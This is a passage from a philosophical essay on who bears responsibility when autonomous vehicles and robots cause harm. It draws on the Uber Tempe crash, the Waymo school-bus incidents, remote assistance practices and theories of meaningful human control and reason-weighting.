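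Uber supervised its drivers loosely. Until the autumn of 2017 it had put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then introduced the tablet and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The cameras recorded every driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 managers reviewing the recordings caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

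The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention, Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so its finding of probable cause does not establish who was morally responsible.

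Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed the probation, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

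### How long people can keep watching

The NTSB treats streaming a television show at the wheel as a typical result of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. Researchers have found this tendency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. The NTSB also counted inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 that Nyholm discusses.

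Supervisors become more complacent as a robot becomes more reliable. When failures are rare, people learn to be careless and get worse at detecting them, so a robot that goes wrong once a year may have a less attentive supervisor than one that goes wrong every day. Sterz and colleagues add that turning to other tasks can be rational when a system works reliably.

The driver at Tempe had little time to take over, but it could have been enough. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. An attentive driver could have avoided the collision by braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. Allowing that such a driver might have seen Herzberg earlier, the NTSB estimated that they would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. These figures apply only to that road and speed, and to someone already looking ahead.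 Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact, and the alert came 0.8 seconds later.

The Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It isn't, but a driver who had been watching would not have needed to respond instantly. The arrangement instead required one person to keep watching, lap after lap, for an emergency that hardly ever came. After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that raises an alarm when the driver looks away for several seconds.

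### "She was the supervisor, so she is responsible"

Said quickly, this sounds like a complete argument about Vasquez. It needs several premises:

1. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.
2. She had the power to prevent the collision.
3. She could have known about the danger in time.
4. She had enough control over her attention to do the job.
5. A person who fails in such a duty, under these conditions, is responsible for the resulting harm.
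6. So Vasquez was responsible for Herzberg's death.

The first premise is true but limited. Vasquez had mainly two of Sheridan's five functions, monitoring and intervening. Uber's engineers and managers planned the tests, configured the car and decided what to change afterwards. She reported odd events to them, but she could not bring back the second crew member or switch on the Volvo's emergency braking.

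She did have causal power, since braking or steering would have disengaged the system at once, but she had to use it early. By the time the software registered an emergency, only very hard braking could have helped.

A supervisor's knowledge should be judged by what she could have found out. Vasquez did not see Herzberg until it was too late because she was looking elsewhere. The NTSB found that her line of sight was clear from the moment the radar detected something, and that the street lighting was good enough. She ought to have known Herzberg was there, just as the driver who never learned the rule about red lights ought to have known it.

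The premise about attention is the most doubtful. If people are as bad at this kind of monitoring as the NTSB believes, a lapse after half an hour of uneventful driving is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by a loss of self-control. That would be a strong excuse if Vasquez had drifted off while facing the road. But the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. Fatigue and boredom don't explain a choice she made at the start, when she had self-control and knew what her job was.

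The fifth premise is acceptable if "responsible" means bearing some of the responsibility. On that reading, the argument shows that Vasquez was partly to blame for the death, but not that she was solely or even mainly to blame. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, so her responsibility does not excuse the managers at Uber, who also met Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The managers could have kept two people in the car, had already caught 18 drivers using phones, and made their decisions in offices with time to think.

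### Being able to disagree with the machine

Vasquez could overrule the car at any time, but other supervisors see only the choices that software has selected for them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, a signal announced a critical situation. After ten seconds the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, the software greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced one.

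Participants with a single option felt less responsible than all the others, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another. The single-option group chose correctly more often and more quickly, but cutting the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy. In this experiment, the software improved performance only when it left people to accept or refuse a single action. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

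Faas and colleagues measured what untrained people felt after a simulated crash, but people can feel responsible without being responsible. A designer could exploit this by giving a supervisor only two bad options, so that she feels she has made a choice even though she could not have prevented the harm. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that offering them should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

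Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes how organisations can produce a similar result unintentionally. He discusses drone swarms that search disaster areas, supervised by a few people who see information that software has already filtered and ranked. A rule that a human must approve each step in practice becomes a dashboard prompt that somebody has to confirm. The operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or to interpret the situation differently. Longo expects the operator nearest to the system to be blamed, becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

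Longo holds that people must be able to contest what the system does, as well as understand it and answer for it. If the hospital's fleet software proposes sending a robot through the crowded entrance hall, the site supervisor needs to see why, have time to consider another route, and be free to refuse without harming her own record. A stop button alone would not provide this. Rules meant to make supervisors accountable can discourage them from refusing. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand. They also suggest asking people to form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, which seems to reduce its influence on them, though people like such systems less. This is practical when a supervisor is approving a new route, but not when a robot is about to hit someone.

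### Oversight before the robot acts

Because people are bad at monitoring, Baum and colleagues propose moving part of the work to before and after the machine acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their example is a software agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would save her no time, but she would miss what mattered if she looked only at monthly totals. She therefore sets the agent's rules, values and limits in advance and specifies when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. She can still intervene while the agent works, but the instructions determine when she does.

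A hospital could forbid its delivery robots to leave their lane during visiting hours, make them slow to walking pace near the lifts, and require them to stop and call for remote assistance when something blocks the way. Somebody would then have to read the records of near misses. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and different people are responsible for each. The hospital may have set the wrong limits, the maker may have coded them wrongly, the robot may have broken them, or nobody may have read the records.

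The decisive failures at Tempe were mostly of the first and last kinds. Uber specified that the car would wait one second without warning the driver, and its managers did not watch the recordings. The car had a rule for alerting the driver, but it produced an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Baum and colleagues say this role carries "strict moral answerability". Whoever set the terms must explain what happened, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The hospital's director therefore owes the visitor an explanation. This does not make her blameworthy, so strict answerability fills only part of a responsibility gap.

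The proposal suits correspondence better than heavy machines. An agent that answers letters too brusquely does its damage over many messages, and its owner can correct it along the way. A robot can break someone's wrist in a second, and inspecting the records later will not undo the injury. Advance limits on speed and space therefore matter more for robots than for software, and some live supervision will usually still be necessary. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that setting rules in advance gives people an illusion of control.

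Another objection is that both kinds of oversight emphasise control too much, when responsibility depends more on keeping people competent and regularly appraising their work. Longo's account gives this some support, since it includes training, certification, incident review and the appraisal of operators over time among the arrangements that can sustain or erode human judgement. The Tempe crash supports it too. Vasquez had a working brake and three weeks of training, but nobody was checking whether she still did what she had been taught. Regular appraisal would probably have done more to protect Herzberg than a better brake. Still, competence cannot fully replace control. However well the hospital trains its site supervisor and however often it reviews her work, she is not to blame for a collision if her stop command never reaches the robot.

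## Control: who can start, steer or stop the robot

The site supervisor, the hospital and the maker control the robot in different ways. The supervisor can stop it with a button, the hospital decides where and at what hours it runs, and the maker can change its behaviour overnight with an update. Nyholm's question about who is currently able to start, take over or stop a machine covers only control at the moment of the accident, and a fuller account needs to include at least four kinds of control.

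| Kind of control | Who typically has it | Time scale | What the holder can be responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the robot directly | The robot's own software, or sometimes a driver or distant worker | Fractions of a second | How a person moved the robot, and the immediate result |
| Stopping it | A site supervisor, a remote worker, anyone near a stop button | Seconds | Not preventing a harm that they saw, or had a duty to look out for |
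| Setting its task and limits | The owner, the fleet's manager, the person who sends it out | Minutes to months | Exposing people to a danger they could have foreseen |
| Changing its software | The maker | Days to months | Faults it introduced, or knew about and left in place |

Stopping a robot can be dangerous, so the power to stop it is less useful than it sounds. A delivery robot that stops in a fire door blocks the way out. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a tool for cars that stop in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A trained worker can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic.

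Controlling robots through their software is slow but reaches every robot at once. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses. After the change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had new software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify.

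Waymo repaired the fault eight weeks after the first known case. No passenger or remote worker could have repaired it. Perhaps nobody at Waymo could have foreseen the first case, but once the engineers had found the fault, the company was responsible for how fast it acted and for letting the cars keep running in the meantime.

### Passing control between a robot and a person

Some robots switch between acting alone and acting under human direction. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers on this approach, which they call variable autonomy. They define it as a way of working together in which the robot's level of autonomy changes with the context during operation. For example, a distant worker might steer a rescue robot through rubble while the connection is good, and the robot might carry on alone where the signal fails.

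Reinmund and colleagues also use a distinction from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank between shared control, in which the human and the computer work at the same time, and traded control, in which they take turns. A driver who steers while the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead is sharing control, whereas switching on a system that does all the driving is an example of traded control.

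Traded control requires a handover, which ideally goes like this:

1. The robot's software or a person detects that whoever is in control should not continue.
2. One side requests or offers control and passes on the information that the other will need.
3. The receiver understands the situation and accepts.
4. Control changes hands, and both sides have confirmation that it has.

A robot may call for help when it is stuck, or a person may step in after seeing a danger that the robot's sensors have missed. In an emergency, a person may simply take the controls.

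The dangerous period in a handover is between the request and the acceptance. Suppose the hospital robot is rolling down a ramp when its software calls for a worker with a joystick. If the software releases the motors as soon as it sends the request, the robot coasts with nobody controlling it until the worker takes over. When a handover is badly timed, it is also misleading to focus on who had control last. At Tempe, Vasquez was formally in sole control when the car hit Herzberg, because Uber's system had disengaged an instant earlier, but by then she could do nothing with it.

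*Beyond Asimov*, by Robin Murphy and David Woods (2009), makes the smooth transfer of control a requirement of robot design. It rewrites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for the people who build and use real robots. The first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this protection allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the other two laws.

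The law about roles helps settle who may request control and who may accept it. A hospital visitor, for example, should be able to stop the robot but not steer it. The law about self-protection suggests that the robot should keep itself and the people around it safe until somebody has accepted control.

Some makers of driverless cars plan for lost connections. If a Motional car loses its connection while a remote worker is helping it, it is meant to reach or keep a safe position on its own and come to a controlled stop. This avoids a period with nobody in charge, but only if the robot can do something safe by itself.

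A reasonable rule is that whoever gives up control remains responsible until someone else accepts it. A site supervisor who goes home before her replacement logs in is still responsible for the fleet. When software gives up control, the rule has to apply to the organisation that designed the handover, because software cannot be responsible. Reinmund and colleagues ask who should be accountable if control over a robot's capabilities changes unexpectedly, and report that few if any studies connect variable autonomy with responsibility.

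### Remote assistance and teleoperation

A remote worker can help a robot by advising it or by controlling its movements. The NTSB, following the car industry's standard, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote human provides to a vehicle that is driving itself. In teleoperation, the worker drives the vehicle.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote workers help driverless vehicles. Motional replied that its workers do not steer, brake or accelerate. The car generates a plan, and the worker approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. Tesla replied that, as a last resort, its workers can take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

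Delay matters far more in teleoperation, because the worker steers by pictures of where the car was a moment ago. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. No research or federal standard establishes how much delay is safe for remote assistance, in which the car keeps sensing the road while it waits. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving depends on those workers.

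Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote workers do not continuously monitor any car. They respond to requests from cars with advice, which the driving system can use or reject. About 70 workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They are not supervisors, because nobody has asked them to watch a particular car.

Remote workers also cannot prevent a sudden collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car and does not design remote assistance for it, so this worker's responsibility began after the impact.

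Advice can amount to control. Suppose a driver at a junction cannot see past a parked van and asks her passenger whether the road is clear. He says yes without looking, and she pulls out and hits a cyclist. The passenger is partly responsible, because she relied on him for what she could not see. Similarly, a remote worker who answers a self-driving car's questions has more control when the car cannot check the answers.

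### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers approaching the bus to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

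NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video evidence, gives the next events in this order:

1. Three vehicles travelling in the same direction as the bus went past it.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, this one travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
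4. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
6. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the worker gave the wrong answer.

While the car waited, its own software held it still, and no human was watching over it. The worker became involved only when the question arrived. From then until the car moved off, the worker was an operator in a limited sense, unable to steer or brake but able to give an answer that could start the car. The NTSB's account does not establish that the answer did start it. Waymo says its cars can reject advice and resolve most of their requests before a worker replies. But this car stayed where it was until after the reply, so Markey's office is probably right that it relied on the wrong information.

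All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies may have meant something narrower, since Motional's example of advice that a car would refuse is a route with an object in the way. The lane beside the bus may well have been empty, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The car had requested help in determining whether the bus's signals were active, so it was badly placed to correct the answer.

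How much blame the worker deserves depends on facts that are not yet public, such as what the pictures showed and how long the worker had to look at them. The question was badly worded, since "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Markey's office asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures, but neither explanation looks likely. Waymo's workers with foreign licences are in the Philippines, not Michigan. The company puts the typical one-way delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds, which is too short to matter, because the stop arms were out both before and after the answer.

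Waymo had more control than the worker, and for longer. It wrote the question, trained the worker and decided where its cars would be at 7.55 on a school day. In November 2025 the Austin school district had asked it to stop operating while school buses were running. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied or planned to. He noted that the district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused its request (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

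Waymo argued that none of these incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. The East Oltorf Street incident gives this some support, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers. Waymo may have been right to keep its cars running, but by defending that choice it accepted that it could have stopped them.

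Most of the incidents happened after the software repair of November 2025, so on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. The repair was aimed at cars that drove on to avoid holding up a bus. On 12 January the car stopped, then started again after a worker gave a wrong answer, so the repair might have worked as intended without preventing that incident.

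### A remote worker in the house

Home humanoids can give a distant worker much more direct control. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for housework. For chores NEO did not know, 1X offered owners a session with a "1X Expert", who would guide the robot remotely while its software learned from the work. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for *The Wall Street Journal* that month, a worker in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. 1X promised that its workers would connect only with the owner's approval and that owners could put parts of the home off limits.

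Suppose such a worker is using the robot to carry a pan of hot soup and spills it on the owner's guest. This worker chose the movement and could see the room, which makes them far easier to identify as responsible than the worker in Michigan, who answered one question about a street. The owner approved the session, controlled the task and its limits, and could have asked the guest to leave the kitchen. But the owner has to trust that 1X trained the worker and built a robot that can hold a pan. 1X has several kinds of control at once, because it makes the robot and employs the worker.

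Even here the worker does not control everything. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that a humanoid's functions run at very different speeds. In one system they describe, slow reasoning sets the general course, another layer updates the movements 200 times a second, and the joints adjust about a thousand times a second. Planning can run on a distant computer, but balance control has to run on the robot, because a late correction can make it fall.

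The worker and the robot therefore share control. The worker moves the robot's hands towards the pan while the software shifts the robot's weight to keep it upright. If the robot topples onto the guest, the worker may have reached too far or the software may have corrected badly, and only a detailed record of what each did could show which.

Losing the connection is also worse for a humanoid than for a car. A car can pull over and wait, and a wheeled robot can usually stop. A humanoid holding a pan has to keep balancing, and should preferably put the pan down. To meet Murphy and Woods's requirement, it would need enough autonomy to do both before the worker loses the connection.

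### Should responsibility ever exceed control?

Many judgements about these cases rely on the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed the control they had. It protects the site supervisor whose stop command never reaches the robot, and it would be a good reason not to blame the Austin incident entirely on a worker who answered one question.

The principle is plausible as a minimum condition for moral responsibility. Someone who could do nothing about a harm, then or earlier, is not to blame for it. The principle is much less plausible as a claim that blame should be proportional to control. The porter by the lift briefly had more power to prevent the collision than the hospital's director, but keeping people safe from the robot wasn't part of his job. Control also doesn't divide neatly into shares. If two people each stand beside a working stop button and watch a robot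 roll towards a child, either could save the child alone, and the other's presence doesn't halve either person's blame.

Even the minimum condition is open to objection, because people are often responsible for things they chose not to control. Suppose the hospital had saved money by buying robots that nobody could stop remotely. When one knocked the visitor down, the hospital could truthfully say that it had no way to stop it. If only control at the moment of the accident mattered, organisations could avoid responsibility by giving up control. Nuro, another company that replied to Markey, describes its software as the "only driver and operator" of its driverless cars. That may accurately describe what moves the car, but it would be a bad reason to excuse the company that decides where the car may go.

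The usual reply is that people also exercise control through their earlier choices. The hospital controlled the risk when it chose which robots to buy, just as the driver with epilepsy controlled it when he got into the car. The tracing condition in theories of meaningful human control is based on a similar idea. It requires that a robot's behaviour be traceable to a person who understands that behaviour and their own responsibility for it.

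This reply preserves the principle, but without limits it makes almost everyone responsible. The nurse could have carried the medicine downstairs herself, and the engineer who wrote the robot's software could have taken another job. An earlier choice should count only if the person knew or should have known that it created the danger, and had a reasonable alternative. The nurse had no reason to expect an accident from an ordinary delivery. The hospital that bought robots without a remote stop should have foreseen the danger, and it could have bought different ones.

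Waymo knew of the danger in Austin because the school district had sent it a list of incidents. It is more open to dispute whether the company had a reasonable alternative. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when its cars are demonstrably breaking traffic laws, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them. Either measure would have cost money, and taking the cars off the road for a few hours a day might have sent some passengers back to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But putting a safety driver in each car during those hours would have kept the service running while someone on board watched for school buses.

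## Preferences: whose goals and reasons the robot follows

Passengers chose where the Waymo cars in Austin went, Waymo decided how readily the cars should get out of a bus's way, and Texas law required them to stop while children were boarding. People can set three things for a robot: an end, a manner and limits. The end is the result the robot should bring about, and the manner is how it should do so, for example how fast it moves or how close it comes to people. Limits, such as traffic law and safety margins, apply whatever the end. Nyholm's question about driving style concerns only the manner.

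Each of these may come from a different party:

| | Self-driving car | Hospital delivery robot | Care robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | The passenger wants to go to the shop | A nurse wants medicine on the fourth floor | A doctor wants the patient to take his tablets at eight |
| Manner | The owner has picked a brisk driving style | The hospital's delivery targets reward speed | The patient wants the robot to keep its distance |
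| Limits | Lawmakers set the speed limit and the maker sets safety margins | The site supervisor closes some corridors | The patient's daughter has barred the robot from the bathroom |

The distinction helps an inquiry find the preference that mattered. If the delivery robot hits a visitor because it was hurrying, the nurse's wish explains why it was in the corridor, but the hospital's targets explain its speed. The distinction is not always clear. A passenger who asks to be at an airport 40 kilometres away in twenty minutes has chosen a speed as well as a destination, and only a limit will keep the car from driving at 120 kilometres an hour.

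Passengers leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who tells a taxi driver "the station, please" doesn't add that she wants to arrive safely. Baum and colleagues point out that human subordinates learn such unstated purposes through training and conversation, whereas an AI agent has no reliable way of doing so, so someone has to spell them out beforehand. For a self-driving car, that person usually works for the manufacturer. The car therefore relies on that person's guess about what the passenger wants, even for preferences she would recognise as her own.

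### Tracking and tracing

In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday action, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces fails the first condition if he sees that he ought to go out and help a stranger but cannot act on that reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may meet the first condition but fail the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

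Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the whole system, including its users, its surroundings and the rules that govern it:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

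The test for tracking is whether the system would behave differently if the reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different. A system can get good results without passing this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but relied on snow in the background to do it. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a hospital robot that had learned to slow down for white gowns would do well on the wards but fail to slow down for a visitor in a red coat.

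A robot does not have to track all human reasons by itself. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the car a separate lane, so that the traffic system as a whole responds to the cyclists' safety.

One condition can be met without the other, and tracing can fail even when both kinds of understanding are present, if no single person has both. In one of their examples, programmers know what a weapon cannot do but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but, because they are poorly trained, overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. That conclusion seems premature, because the definition only requires someone to be in a position to understand that others would hold them to account. Programmers who knew the weapon's limits could probably have worked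 out that they would be held to account for keeping quiet.

Tracking also does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, so it is under meaningful human control and she is clearly to blame. Such control makes it easier to say who is responsible for a robot's conduct.

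The definition also does not specify which humans' reasons the system must track. A robot may ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it follows the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values will disagree about which reasons are relevant. For cars, they suggest that the relevant reasons include all the official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them.

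### From a driver's intention to society's reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place the candidate reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence behaviour. Suppose a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, so that she can get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same movement. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake or steer, are the closest to the behaviour and typically belong to a driver. Plans, such as getting home, are further away. Norms and values, which a society may share and a government may express in law, are the furthest.

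Distance on this scale depends on time and complexity. The plan to get home affects the car's movement only through simpler intentions about turns and speeds, so it is further from the behaviour than they are. Only relative distance matters. For example, a steering command takes about 14 minutes to reach a rover on Mars, but it is still closer to the rover's movement than the purpose of the mission is.

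Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it tracked his nearest intentions. But it did not track his broader plan to reach his destination safely, because it failed to detect the truck and did not pull over when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

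Some psychological evidence supports this seemingly paradoxical idea. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, reviews experiments in which people still felt in control when a machine went against their immediate action, as long as the outcome matched their wider aim. Feeling in control doesn't guarantee being in control, as the drone experiment with greyed-out options also suggests. But these findings show that people don't think of control only as operating a machine directly.

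When reasons conflict, a robot needs some way of choosing between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple policy for a car:

1. Set aside any reason that clashes with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, follow the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two drivers on the same foggy road. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and is driving herself. She is about to hit a wrecked car, but her car cuts the engine and swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to keep going straight. John, who is using the autopilot, sees the wreck and wants to drive past because he is tired. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

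The policy treats both cases the same way. However, Lucy's car overrides one of her intentions to serve another, which she would presumably welcome, while John's car overrides him for the sake of other people. Overriding John may well be justified, but that is because injured people need help and the law requires him to give it, not because of how far those reasons lie from the car's behaviour. A car company's plan to dominate the taxi market is also more distal than a passenger's wish to stop and get out, and nobody thinks the plan should take priority.

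The scale helps list whose reasons are relevant, but it does not settle whose should take priority, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim that it does. They present their policy as one that favours safety over individual freedom, note that a different policy could favour the driver, and say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

### How much each person's reasons should weigh

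In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) says that a primary challenge for tracking is to determine whose reasons and which reasons the system should follow, and what it should do when they conflict. He examines several answers.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that a robot should track only good reasons. A car would then refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge, which seems right. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino where he intends to lose his child's college fund, and Kozlovski doubts that a car should go that far. Another proposal is to give the car explicit moral boundaries in advance. For example, it might be forbidden to drive on lawns except in an emergency, and required to disregard a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. This would protect the flower bed but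 leave the choice of destination to the passenger. Whose reasons count would then depend on who sets the boundaries.

Kozlovski's main objection is that sometimes all the relevant reasons together do not determine a best option. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, since a small pay rise for lawyers would not settle the choice. Kozlovski argues that if designers give each reason a "proximity value" to settle such choices, they may be using a unit of measurement that does not exist.

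As a criticism of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio this is slightly unfair, because their scale only puts reasons in order and needs no exact values. The objection has more force against a robot that really does add up numbers. Suppose a delivery robot is coming up behind a bystander in a corridor and can pass her fast or slowly. The robot's software gives weight *w* to the owner's interests and the remaining 1 − *w* to the bystander's. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

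| | Worth to the owner | Worth to the bystander | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going fast | 10 | 2 | 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w* |
| Going slowly | 6 | 8 | 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w* |

The robot goes fast only if 2 + 8*w* is greater than 8 − 2*w*, so *w* must exceed 0.6. With equal weights, going slowly scores 7 and going fast scores 6. If someone raises *w* to 0.7, going fast scores 7.6 and going slowly scores 6.6. From then on the robot will go fast past every such bystander, although neither the owner nor anyone near the robot has touched a control. Whoever set *w* chose the robot's speed in these cases, perhaps months earlier and in another country.

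Whoever sets the other values in the table also influences what the robot does. For a frail bystander, a fast pass might be worth −6 instead of 2. The robot would then go fast only if *w* were above about 0.78, so at 0.7 it would slow down for her. But this works only if an engineer has given the robot a way to tell that she is frail. The hospital could also forbid fast passing near people, and then *w* would make no difference.

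Kozlovski's objection applies to every number in the table. The owner's 10 might stand for time saved and the bystander's 8 for safety and peace of mind, and no instrument measures both. An engineer who puts them on one scale has already made a moral judgement, even if it looks technical in the code. Kozlovski describes two ways to choose when the reasons do not settle the matter. One is to make the standard of comparison more precise. The other, which the philosopher Ruth Chang defends, is to commit to one of the options. Either way, a person has to make the choice. If the reasons did not settle it, that person cannot defend it by pointing to the calculation and owes the bystander an explanation for it.

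### One ethics setting or many

The best-known debate about who should set such weights concerns rare emergencies in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger choose, using a dial with an altruistic setting that favours other people, an impartial one that counts everyone equally, and an egoistic one that favours the passenger. The maker would have to provide the dial and ensure that the car follows the chosen setting.

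In a more refined version, the dial moves continuously and the car also accounts for probabilities. Suppose the passenger gives his own life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's 0.4. If the car swerves, the passenger has a 0.5 probability of dying, and if it goes straight, the stranger has a 0.9 probability of dying. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the lower score. Swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so it swerves. If the danger to the stranger is 0.7 instead, going straight scores only 0.28, and the car goes straight. With equal weights it would have swerved in both situations, so in the second the passenger's setting exposes the stranger to a 70 per cent risk of death to spare the passenger a 50 per cent risk.

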